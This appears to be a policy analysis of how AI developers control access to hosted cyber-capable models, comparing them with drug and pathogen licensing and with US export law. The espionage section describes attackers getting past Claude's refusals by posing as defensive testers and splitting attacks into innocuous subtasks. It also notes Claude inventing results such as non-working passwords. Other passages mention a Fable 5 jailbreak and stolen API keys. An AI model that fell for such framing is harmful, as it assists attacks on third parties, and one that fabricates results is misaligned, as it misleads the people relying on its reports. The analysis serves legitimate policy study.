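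At this point the firm still can't do its job, because Red Team Access covers only internal use, meaning work on the firm's own code and systems, along with independent bug hunting. Testing a client's systems is external use and needs a second approval. The firm must describe how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive, and a company officer must sign off. The review takes about a week. Anthropic approves each service rather than each client, so the firm can take on new clients without asking again. Pathogen laboratories, by contrast, need government approval for nearly every transfer.

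### How hosting performs the five functions

The developer of a hosted model can refuse any request, even from a customer it approved months ago, whereas a pharmacist can refuse a customer only at the counter. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so even approved customers get the ordinary safeguards until an administrator enables it and it is switched on for the request. Laboratory controls are less precise, since a freezer lock can't limit which vials an approved scientist takes once the freezer is open. The weakness of hosted access is that the server checks accounts rather than the people using them, and an intrusion in April 2026 showed that unapproved people can get in.

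Developers can account for tokens and for approved users, as Anthropic does with its limits of 75 and 25, but they have much more trouble accounting for the dangerous things their models produce. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That number came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The DEA would soon question a drug wholesaler whose sales figures might be too low by a factor of five. The comparison is a little unfair, since models also report flaws that turn out not to be real, and often only the customer can check. Still, it suggests that a developer can log every request and still lack an inventory of the dangerous things its models have produced.

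Hosting works best as a way to monitor use. Anthropic requires participants in its program to let it retain their data, and by default people review whatever its automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support this human review, so Anthropic won't offer the program there except to organisations with an exemption from data retention. No drug regulator has comparable monitoring. The DEA can see what a pharmacy bought and sold, and laboratory cameras record hands moving over a bench, but an AI developer can read the instructions users give the model.

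This view has two gaps. The first is the exemption, which lets some organisations use the program internally without Anthropic retaining their data. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control. These arrangements protect secrets that a bank or power company has good reason to keep, but they leave Anthropic with less to examine if something goes wrong. The second gap would exist even with perfect records, because the wording of a request often doesn't show what the user intends.

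A developer can also withdraw permission quickly. Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. A developer can change the conditions for everyone at once, while a drug regulator that wanted better locks would have to change its rules and then send inspectors to check them. OpenAI told individual members that from 1 September 2026 they would need a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. Accounts without one would drop back to the standard level of access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI can also retire a model on a chosen date, which a regulator cannot do with every tablet of a drug, and it plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027.

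Recovery works much less well for a model's answers than for a pharmacy's stock. A customer who loses access keeps every answer already received, and if Anthropic demanded their deletion, it could not check that all the copies were gone.

Hosting helps least with detecting possession outside the licence. Keeping Ebola virus without registration is a crime in itself, but breaking the terms of a cyber programme is not. Anthropic's stated sanction for serving customers without approval is removal from the programme, though it could also sue for breach of contract. Other laws apply once someone breaks into a computer, and may apply to using a stolen login. In the United States, however, merely holding an exploit that a vetted customer passed on is generally not an offence. Police would usually have to wait for evidence of an attack or a plan for one, a constraint that Congress rejected for pathogens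 in 2002.

### What happens to the answers

When the testing firm saves an exploit to its own disk, it becomes the exploit's custodian. Anthropic has at most a record of supplying it. Anyone at the firm can copy the file, and a thief who breaks into the firm can take it without touching Anthropic's servers. The security conditions on customers matter partly because they protect the model's answers as well as the login.

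Much dangerous information is already outside Anthropic's custody. By October, Anthropic and its Glasswing partners had found more than 33,000 flaws rated critical or high severity. Anthropic (2026) conceded that month that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Many partners were scanning their own software, so they have a strong reason to keep unfixed flaws secret. But about 200 organisations now hold information that would be valuable to an attacker, and Anthropic's control of the weights does not protect it.

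The rules on external use are the main attempt to limit what passes beyond the approved customer. Anthropic divides services and products into three kinds. In a managed service, the approved firm's own staff use Claude on a client's behalf. The client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed, such as a report or repaired code, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. In a constrained product, clients use a tool built on the model, such as a scanner, but can't direct the model or see its raw output. An unconstrained product is any other product for customers, including one that lets them write their own prompts.

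Anthropic has opened these routes slowly. At the start of October it accepted applications only for managed services. By December it also accepted constrained products, but only for defensive work and only if the developer retained data. It didn't yet accept unconstrained products.

OpenAI draws a similar line. It forbids ordinary Daybreak customers from using the scheme in anything they offer to clients, but runs a separate programme for partners. In August it allowed companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike to build the models into security products and managed services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI says in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* that only the partner has direct access to the underlying model. The partner's products are supposed to give clients "curated outputs", and in managed services the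 partner's trained staff enter the prompts.

In a managed service, the provider operates the model for the client, much as a hospital nurse injects morphine without handing the patient the bottle. Clients can't give the model instructions, so they can't secretly use it to attack somebody else's network. They also can't collect raw answers in bulk, which makes distillation harder.

The comparison with morphine fails once the client has the report. An injected dose is used up, but a good penetration-test report explains how the testers got in, often in enough detail for the client's engineers to repeat the attack and check that their repair works. If the flaw is in software that other companies use, an employee of the client could repeat the attack on them. If the testing firm left out the working code, misuse would be harder, but so would checking the repair. None of these rules keeps the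 raw output from the testers, who have to see it to do the work, so a dishonest tester is in much the same position as a dishonest microbiologist.

Keeping custody of a model is still worthwhile when its outputs leak, because defenders can patch the flaws that a leaked exploit uses. This helps only if they patch quickly.

### A custodian that is also the seller

In the cyber programmes, the developer writes the criteria, judges the applicants and earns revenue from those it accepts. Pharmacies and wholesalers also make money from what they guard, but they don't write the criteria for their own licences. Shao reports that OpenAI sees cybersecurity as an important way to increase business sales. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth cybersecurity model of the year, and OpenAI's new chief revenue officer came from a cybersecurity software company. The research firm Gartner forecast that worldwide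 spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. A security firm that is refused access can therefore lose business, whatever the reason for the refusal.

Some evidence suggests that the companies do not sell to everyone who pays. OpenAI states that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access. Anthropic limits the number of users in its upper tiers and turns away unconstrained products, both of which presumably cost it sales. A developer would also suffer badly if investigators traced a major attack to one of its approved customers. But the opioid distributors had reputations to lose and legal duties to guard against diversion, and they still shipped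 billions of pills. A company's commercial caution is therefore more convincing when outsiders can check it.

Anthropic's published criteria are sensible. Anthropic considers the nature of an organisation's work, whether it can verify who the organisation is, and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more careful with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An export licensing officer would ask about many of the same things. But applicants to Anthropic have less recourse than DEA registrants, who must normally get notice and a chance to contest a revocation before it takes effect. Anthropic's guidance tells rejected applicants that they can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but Anthropic also judges the new application.

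When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like it. Such a body could also judge applicants without earning money from their use of the model. So far, the closest thing in Anthropic's programme is the US government's role in reviewing Specialized Access. For Defense and Red Team Access, Anthropic still both sells the model and decides who may buy it.

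## How do unapproved people get access while the weights stay put?

Unapproved people can use a hosted model without copying its weights by exploiting a contractor's login, lying about their purpose, stealing a customer's API key or buying an account from a reseller. This resembles diversion from a licensed pharmacy, where morphine reaches someone the pharmacist would have turned away even though the lock on the cupboard still works.

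### The Mythos Preview intrusion

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and a handful of outsiders gained access the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) broke the story on 21 April, relying on documents and an anonymous source. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* has a longer extract. The outsiders belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members looked for information about unreleased models. Bloomberg's source had permission to use Anthropic's models because of contract work evaluating them. The group used this access and guessed where Anthropic hosted the new model, helped by details that had leaked from Mercor, an AI training startup.

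The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, so there is little doubt that it got in. How it used the model is less certain. The source said that members had not tried any hacking and had set the model simple tasks such as building websites, partly to avoid Anthropic's notice. The source also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

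Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access reached beyond that vendor or affected its core systems. It did not say how many people had got in or whether they had used other models. The group had been using Mythos Preview for two weeks when the story broke, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group reportedly still had access.

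Heise's *Anthropic's dangerous AI Mythos* reports that Anthropic had apparently not noticed the group. techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who pointed out that the company can "log and track model use" and so had the means to spot them. That is fair, but a filter that looks for dangerous requests would not flag a request for a simple website. Anthropic would have had to check who was asking, and the requests came through a vendor that had good reason to use Anthropic's models.

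David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen". He also concluded that China must already have gained access, but offered no evidence. The leak came through a contractor rather than a partner, so Anthropic had even more people to worry about. Under the pathogen rules' broad definition of access, the contractor's staff would have needed clearance for Mythos Preview as soon as they could reach it, whether or not Anthropic meant them to use it.

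### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude Code was on general sale, so the group did not have to pass any special vetting. The report doesn't explain how the group obtained its accounts.

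The group did have to get past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. Its members claimed to be doing defensive testing for legitimate cybersecurity firms. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the group had to check what it reported. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the views of independent analysts, who thought the hacking tools were unsophisticated but the coordination and volume were new.

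The volume of requests also gave the group away. At its peak, Anthropic reports, the group was making thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. Anthropic could monitor every request on the servers where the model ran, but no single request looked bad enough to raise an alarm, and its systems detected the attack only after it had gone on for some time. A more patient attacker would presumably have taken longer to catch, so seeing every request is less useful to a developer than it sounds unless something connects the requests to one another.

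Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims. By then the group had stolen data from some victims. It had also apparently passed its access to victims' networks to other teams, and closing a Claude account does not remove that access. Anthropic says it has since improved its automated filters and begun working on earlier detection.

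An investigation like this depends on records. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system for business customers that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. This should help with customers whose data Anthropic previously couldn't keep or review. But after the system flags a user, it is harder to trace what that user did last month if the conversations weren't stored.

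### Stolen keys

Some criminal groups now break into computers solely to steal AI keys and logins. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a market in which brokers sell these to resellers, who use each one until its allowance runs out. The keys most often come from customers who published them by accident, for example in an app or public code. A thief can sell the key or run attacks at the owner's expense, and whatever the thief does appears under the owner's name.

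In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the requests with the owners' normal traffic. The activist attacked 42 organisations, mainly political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist broke into at least 14 of them and took data that included records of party donors and members. In another case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a victim's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

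Anthropic stresses that the thieves took these keys from customers and never got into its own systems. That matters for deciding who was at fault, but much less for licensing, because the approval is tied to the account the thief is using.

A Russian-speaking criminal tried to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The attacker first tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. More than a dozen attempts to reach the unreleased model all failed. Those failures are encouraging after what happened in April, but this is Anthropic's own account, and a company can report only the attempts it detects. The Discord group had succeeded with much less effort through the same kind of company, a vendor that evaluates models.

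Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models in the period. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The restrictions and safeguards on the stronger models may have worked. The attackers may also not have needed those models, since they mostly relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. Both explanations are probably true, and the second limits how much harm requiring a licence for the most capable models can prevent.

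### Resold accounts and false identities

Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one office building in Beijing's Haidian district sell Chinese customers access to Claude, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Anthropic and OpenAI ban the use of their models in China, but resellers advertise openly and take payment in yuan, according to *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026). They forward each customer's requests through accounts registered abroad, so the developer sees the foreign account and not the person who wrote the request.

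Some resellers cheat their own customers. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap Claude access, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. People who buy diverted pills similarly risk getting something other than what they paid for.

Anthropic blocks accounts it catches, but Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) reports that the middlemen constantly look for replacements. The Russian newspaper estimates that grey-market buyers have brought Anthropic up to $2.3 billion in revenue. If that is roughly right, Anthropic, like opioid wholesalers before it, has a commercial reason not to look too hard for these buyers.

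However, it has introduced identity checks, which cost it some of those sales. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Chinese sellers have responded with synthetic documents and stand-in account holders. Better software may catch a fake passport, but a stand-in is harder to catch because the passport and the face are both real. The nearest equivalent in drug control is a patient who collects a valid prescription and sells the tablets.

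This makes bans less effective than they look. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, but nobody outside the company can tell how many of the people behind them came back under another name. A doctor who loses a DEA registration would find it much harder to return under another name, because the medical licence behind the registration is in the doctor's own name.

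An attacker may also have a real identity and a plausible career. Anthropic traced one espionage operation, aimed at about fifty organisations, to a group in China that included two computing undergraduates. One had been an intern at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. One of the ShinyHunters attackers claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies they had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, an extortionist had the kind of record that vetters look for.

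### What a ban can and cannot undo

Once something has gone wrong, the main advantage of hosted access over physical goods is that the developer can revoke it. An AI developer that discovers a stolen account can close it within minutes, and the thief is left with no copy of the model. By the time a pharmacy discovers that an employee has been selling its oxycodone, the pills are gone and most have been swallowed.

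The advantage depends on how quickly someone closes a stolen account, because the account keeps working until then or until it reaches a spending limit, whereas a stolen bottle holds a fixed number of pills. The Discord group had access for at least two weeks, the ShinyHunters affiliates for about three weeks with one key, and the French activist for a month. These delays are much shorter than the two years between a pharmacy's stock counts, but they are long for a model that can work on an attack day and night.

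The closest equivalent to a stock count for a hosted model is the customer's bill, which can reveal stolen access. A customer who normally spends $200 a month will ask why they suddenly owe $9,000. Thieves leave a much smaller discrepancy if they spread their use across many keys and keep each one close to its owner's normal pattern.

Closing the account also comes too late for anything the user has already saved. The group with the two undergraduates ran automated searches for flaws in security products and network equipment, and one search found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but the group kept the exploits it had written. The Discord group, if what it said is true, had saved little more than some simple websites, so cutting off its access would have taken away nearly everything it had gained.

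But the developer may still have a record of what the user took, whereas a pharmacist can't trace each missing pill to the person about to take it. Anthropic could warn victims in 2025 because it could see whom the group had attacked. In principle, it could also tell a software maker which flaw an attacker had found, so that the maker could fix it before the exploit was widely used.

### Which rules close which routes

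The vetted cyber programmes have rules that address most of these routes, though many of the rules are newer than the incidents.

| Route | Closest drug case | Rules that help | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's access | Employee opens a cupboard meant for others | Access for named team members only | The developer's own vendors |
| False purpose | Patient fakes pain | Proof of business, contracts and certificates | Qualified people with bad intentions |
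| Stolen key or login | Stolen prescription pad | Short-lived credentials, passkeys, approved internet addresses | Intruders inside the customer's systems |
| Resold account | Patient sells tablets | Resale bans, identity checks, limits on users | Stand-ins and fake companies |

Vetting helps most against users who lie about their purpose. In 2025 Claude had only the spies' word that they worked for security firms. A firm that applies for Anthropic's Red Team Access in 2026 must support that claim with evidence. A state intelligence service could set up a company and wait until it qualified, but that would take time and leave records. The same requirements make resale far more expensive in the upper tiers, because a reseller needs a qualifying company rather than a stand-in with a passport. The reseller would also risk losing the whole company's access instead of one cheap account.

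The rules on credentials shorten a theft more than they prevent it. Anthropic's seven-day limit on keys would have ended the ShinyHunters affiliates' three-week run after a week at most, unless they could also steal the next key. Anthropic describes malicious software that makes this possible by staying on a victim's computer and sending the thief each new login after the old one stops working. Credentials that expire within hours have the same weakness if the intruder is still on the machine that requests them. OpenAI's list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber stops a thief who uses a stolen login from elsewhere, but not one who works from inside the customer's network.

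The programme rules apply to customers, so they cover access through contractors least, and the April intrusion came through a company that worked for Anthropic. Vendors who test models need early access, often before the safeguards are finished. Anthropic could give each of these vendors a separate login that works for one named model and expires when the contract ends. Pathogen laboratories already work under similar rules.

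## Does the law treat remote use of a model as a transfer?

The vetting programmes for cyber models rest on contracts, so a customer who breaks the rules mostly risks losing access. Breaching a state licence would carry legal penalties. In June 2026 the US government came close to imposing such a licence when it told Anthropic that foreigners needed one to use its two newest models. The order relied on export law, which controls transfers, so it was lawful only if answering a user's prompt counts as transferring something to them. Under existing law, the government's case for that is weak.

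### Encryption, gun files and hacking tools

Export law has dealt before with things that are easy to copy. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, so anyone sending it abroad needed a State Department licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges.

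The rules exempted information in the public domain, such as a book that anyone could buy. In 1995 MIT Press therefore published a book of PGP's source code, the version of a program that people can read and edit. The book could go abroad without a licence, but a disk containing the same text needed one. European volunteers later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

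Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued over the State Department's requirement that he get a licence before publishing an encryption program online. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government changed the rules, and from January 2000 people could post encryption source code online if they told the government the web address.

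Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the encryption controls failed, because the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software while industry pressed for change. But the controls restrained companies for a while. Netscape, for example, shipped a weaker version of its browser abroad for several years. A company with customers and an address has more to lose than a programmer who gives code away, and the developers of hosted models are such companies.

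In May 2013, a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted designs for 3D-printing a mostly plastic pistol. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times within days. The State Department then told the group to take them down because, it said, posting them online exported technical data about weapons. The group complied, but copies stayed up on file-sharing sites. The public-domain exemption didn't help the group, because the department held that people needed permission to put such data in the public domain.

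Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and the government settled in 2018 by agreeing to let it publish its gun files. Several states went to court to stop that. The government then moved most civilian firearms to the Commerce Department's export rules. Those rules normally exempt published information, but the government wrote an exception that, since 2021, has generally required a licence to post certain ready-to-print gun files online. Model weights are also ready to use, so Commerce could try to write a similar exception for them. It would face the same free-speech objections and could not recall copies that people already had.

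About forty countries coordinate their export rules for weapons and for goods with both civilian and military uses through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2013 its members agreed to control hacking tools related to "intrusion software", partly because European companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. The controls covered the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing it, but they did not cover the intrusion software itself, and published tools stayed exempt.

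When the Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product. The department withdrew the proposal, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The American rules took effect in 2022. They allow most sales of cyber tools without a licence and mainly restrict sales to certain buyers, such as governments in countries of concern. It took nine years to write a rule that even roughly separated attackers' trade from defenders', and the distinction depends largely on who receives the tool and why.

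### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that extended export controls to model weights. The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Department's control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It also sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies got the easiest terms, countries under arms embargoes faced near-total restrictions, and the rest faced limits on the computing power they could import.

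The rule exempted published weights, however large the model. The practical reason, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain a model's distribution once its weights are public. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one was free to download. As open models improved, the rule would have covered fewer closed ones.

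In May 2025, before the rule's main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, and it did not replace it. Some lawyers describe the rule as rescinded and others only as unenforced, but no developer has had to follow it. Even in force, the rule would have had little effect on ordinary customers of a hosted model, because it controlled the movement of weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the rule did not address whether a model as a whole counted as controlled technology.

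### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, in June 2026. According to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, the government intervened three days later. Anthropic's more specialised Mythos 5 was already restricted.

The dispute began when a researcher at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Reddie reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

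*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious the finding was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Someone defending a system would ask for the same thing, so that description alone doesn't show whether the safeguards had failed.

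On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Department. The department uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often sent them to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular buyers, but this one required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

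A foreign person here is, broadly, an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or a company not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users that covered. A billing address shows roughly where someone lives, but a filter based on location would have misclassified both a French student in Boston and an American in Paris. Anthropic therefore turned both models off for everyone the same day. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing them, was among those who lost access.

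Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote again. He had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. An annex to the letter listed the partners, and their foreign employees and Anthropic's no longer needed a licence. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 1 July it restored Fable 5 to users abroad, with tighter safeguards.

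For a few days, the government was licensing the users of a hosted model by approving a list of organisations, which Anthropic enforced on its servers. As a test of custody this went well, since Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours and then readmitted selected users. The difficulty was that the government chose to restrict access by nationality, as export law does. Anthropic had not recorded its users' nationalities, and nationality is a weak indicator of whether someone plans to break into a computer.

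### Is an answer an export?

Suppose a Canadian programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5, running in a data centre in Virginia, to find the bug in a payroll program. The model's weights stay in Virginia, and a few hundred words of output reach Toronto. US export law covers sending an item out of the country. It also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which it calls a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The programmer would need a licence only if using the model counted as receiving it, or if the law controlled the output.

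The government took the first view. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the fullest analysis of the order, finds little support for it in the department's own rules. The department explained when it revised its definitions in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who types a prompt sees no weights, source code or design. But export law could apply to Anthropic's foreign engineers if they work directly with the weights, according to both Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the people needed to fix a faulty safeguard.

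The department's past treatment of cloud services also counts against it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export bureau said that letting customers use software remotely is not an export if they aren't given the technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website when the order came. An agency may change its position, but it normally has to give reasons, and a private letter to one company is an odd way to reverse one that a whole industry depends on.

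The government's best reply is that the old opinions dealt with ordinary software, while access to a leading model can give a customer much of what makes the model valuable. Distillation, training a new model on an existing one's answers, supports this reply. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way. The government could argue that if enough answers can reproduce an ability, selling answers transfers that ability a piece at a time.

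Harvard Law Review answers the concern about distillation with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can barely read. With enough work, a skilled engineer can sometimes recover something like the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release of source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat a release of the model.

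The comparison is limited because the exclusion applies to foreigners inside the United States, while sending object code abroad is still an export. Distillation may also cost far less than reverse engineering. But it requires many answers from the model, so the argument would justify a licence for bulk use much more readily than one for the programmer in Toronto with a single payroll bug.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The law defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use certain other items. A detailed answer on how to build a hacking system might qualify, and that answer does reach the user. The Wassenaar entry on knowledge for developing intrusion software is an obvious candidate for the relevant control, although its exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks would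 protect much defensive work.

This theory is more convincing than the claim that every use of a model exports it, but it supports a much narrower order. Commerce would have to identify which answers it meant and which controlled items they helped someone develop. It did neither, and instead imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name. Mayer Brown adds that the department's regulations cover only information "required" for an item, while the statute uses the word "necessary". An explanation of why a payroll program adds up wrongly does not need a licence, so a ban on all foreign use makes sense under this theory only if Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

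Commerce cited two grounds in its letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about those services, but knows of no precedent for using that worry to justify a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

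A rule limited to users in China would be easy to evade, because Chinese customers already reach Claude through accounts registered in other countries. That is a reason for a broader rule, but resellers can also register accounts in the names of Americans, and the order did not require Americans to have a licence. It blocked them only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from everyone else.

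Anthropic might also have tried the exemption for published software, which Harvard Law Review considers plausible for a model in such wide use. This argument is hard to reconcile with the others, because Anthropic hasn't published the model if customers receive only a service. If using the model does count as receiving it, a model on sale to the public looks more like published software, though Anthropic bars users in some countries and restricts what customers may do with the answers.

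Sanctions law would have avoided the question of what counts as an export, because it can cover services. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But that Act exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and a court might well treat a chatbot's answers the same way.

Overall, the arguments favour treating remote use as a service. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework behind the order at least facially plausible, and a court could defer to the government on national security. But to win outright, the government would have to persuade judges that a model has been exported to a customer who never receives it.

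### A lawsuit and two bills

On 23 June, an Anthropic customer took the question to federal court in Washington by suing the government. The customer, Legion LegalTech, is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It built its product on Anthropic's models and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to cancel the order.

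There has been no ruling on whether remote use is an export, and Legion's case may never produce one. Anthropic restored Fable 5 eight days after Legion sued, which gave Legion most of what it wanted, and courts usually dismiss a case once there is nothing left to fix. Congress has also exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most ordinary court review, so Legion has to show that the government went beyond the Act or broke some other law, such as the Constitution. Showing that the order was unreasonable would not be enough.

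Congress had begun working on the same gap before the Fable 5 dispute. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, said in *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026) that existing physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Opponents of the June order can quote his statement against the government, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power that the Commerce Department already had. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

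The *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department regulate any foreign person's use, over any network connection, of an item under its jurisdiction, if the department decided that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Lawler and other supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting American AI chips that they are not allowed to buy, but the House wrote the bill broadly enough to cover models too. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists software offered as a service among the things the department could then control.

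The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which four senators introduced, is much narrower. It covers only items on the Commerce control list and only "foreign persons of concern", meaning governments, companies and people under the jurisdiction of China and a few other adversaries. It also covers only rented infrastructure, such as chips and storage on which customers run their own software. Someone who chats with Claude is using finished software, so the bill would not apply. The power it grants would end after ten years.

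The table compares what the Commerce Department can license now with what it could license under each bill.

| Who is doing what | Now | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Canadian in Toronto uses a hosted American model | Disputed | Could need a licence | Not covered |
| A French student in Boston does the same | Disputed | Could need a licence | Not covered |
| A Chinese company rents listed American chips to train a hacking model | Generally no licence, with exceptions such as military intelligence | Could need a licence | Could need a licence |
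| An American at home uses a hosted model | No licence | No licence | No licence |

The House bill would also fill a gap in hosted custody, where unapproved use often breaches only a contract. It would penalise foreigners who use a controlled item without a required licence, as well as companies that let them. This would be somewhat like the possession offence in pathogen law, but it would not cover American users.

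Neither version had become law by the summer. PolicySoup's bill summary, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists the House bill as still with the Senate Banking Committee. In June Lawler offered the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. On 26 June two House members introduced a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the reporting would be voluntary.

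### The voluntary framework

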